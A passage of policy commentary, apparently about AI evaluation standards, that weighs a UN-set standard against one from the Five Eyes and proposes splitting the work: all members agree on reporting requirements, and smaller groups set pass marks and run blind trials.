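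A UN standard would address the complaint about authorship better than anything the Five Eyes could publish, because China and Russia would have helped to write it. But they could also help to weaken it, or delay it until it was no longer useful. The division over Russia's resolution, in the same week as Guterres's speeches, suggests that a standard is likely to take longer than a year.

Governments could limit that risk by asking the UN to set only part of the standard. All members might agree on what a finding must contain, how evaluators should record their tests, and when a state must report an incident. Smaller groups could then set the pass mark for recognition and run the blind trials, provided any state could take them. China would still object to its rivals examining it, but it would have had a vote on what the examination covered.
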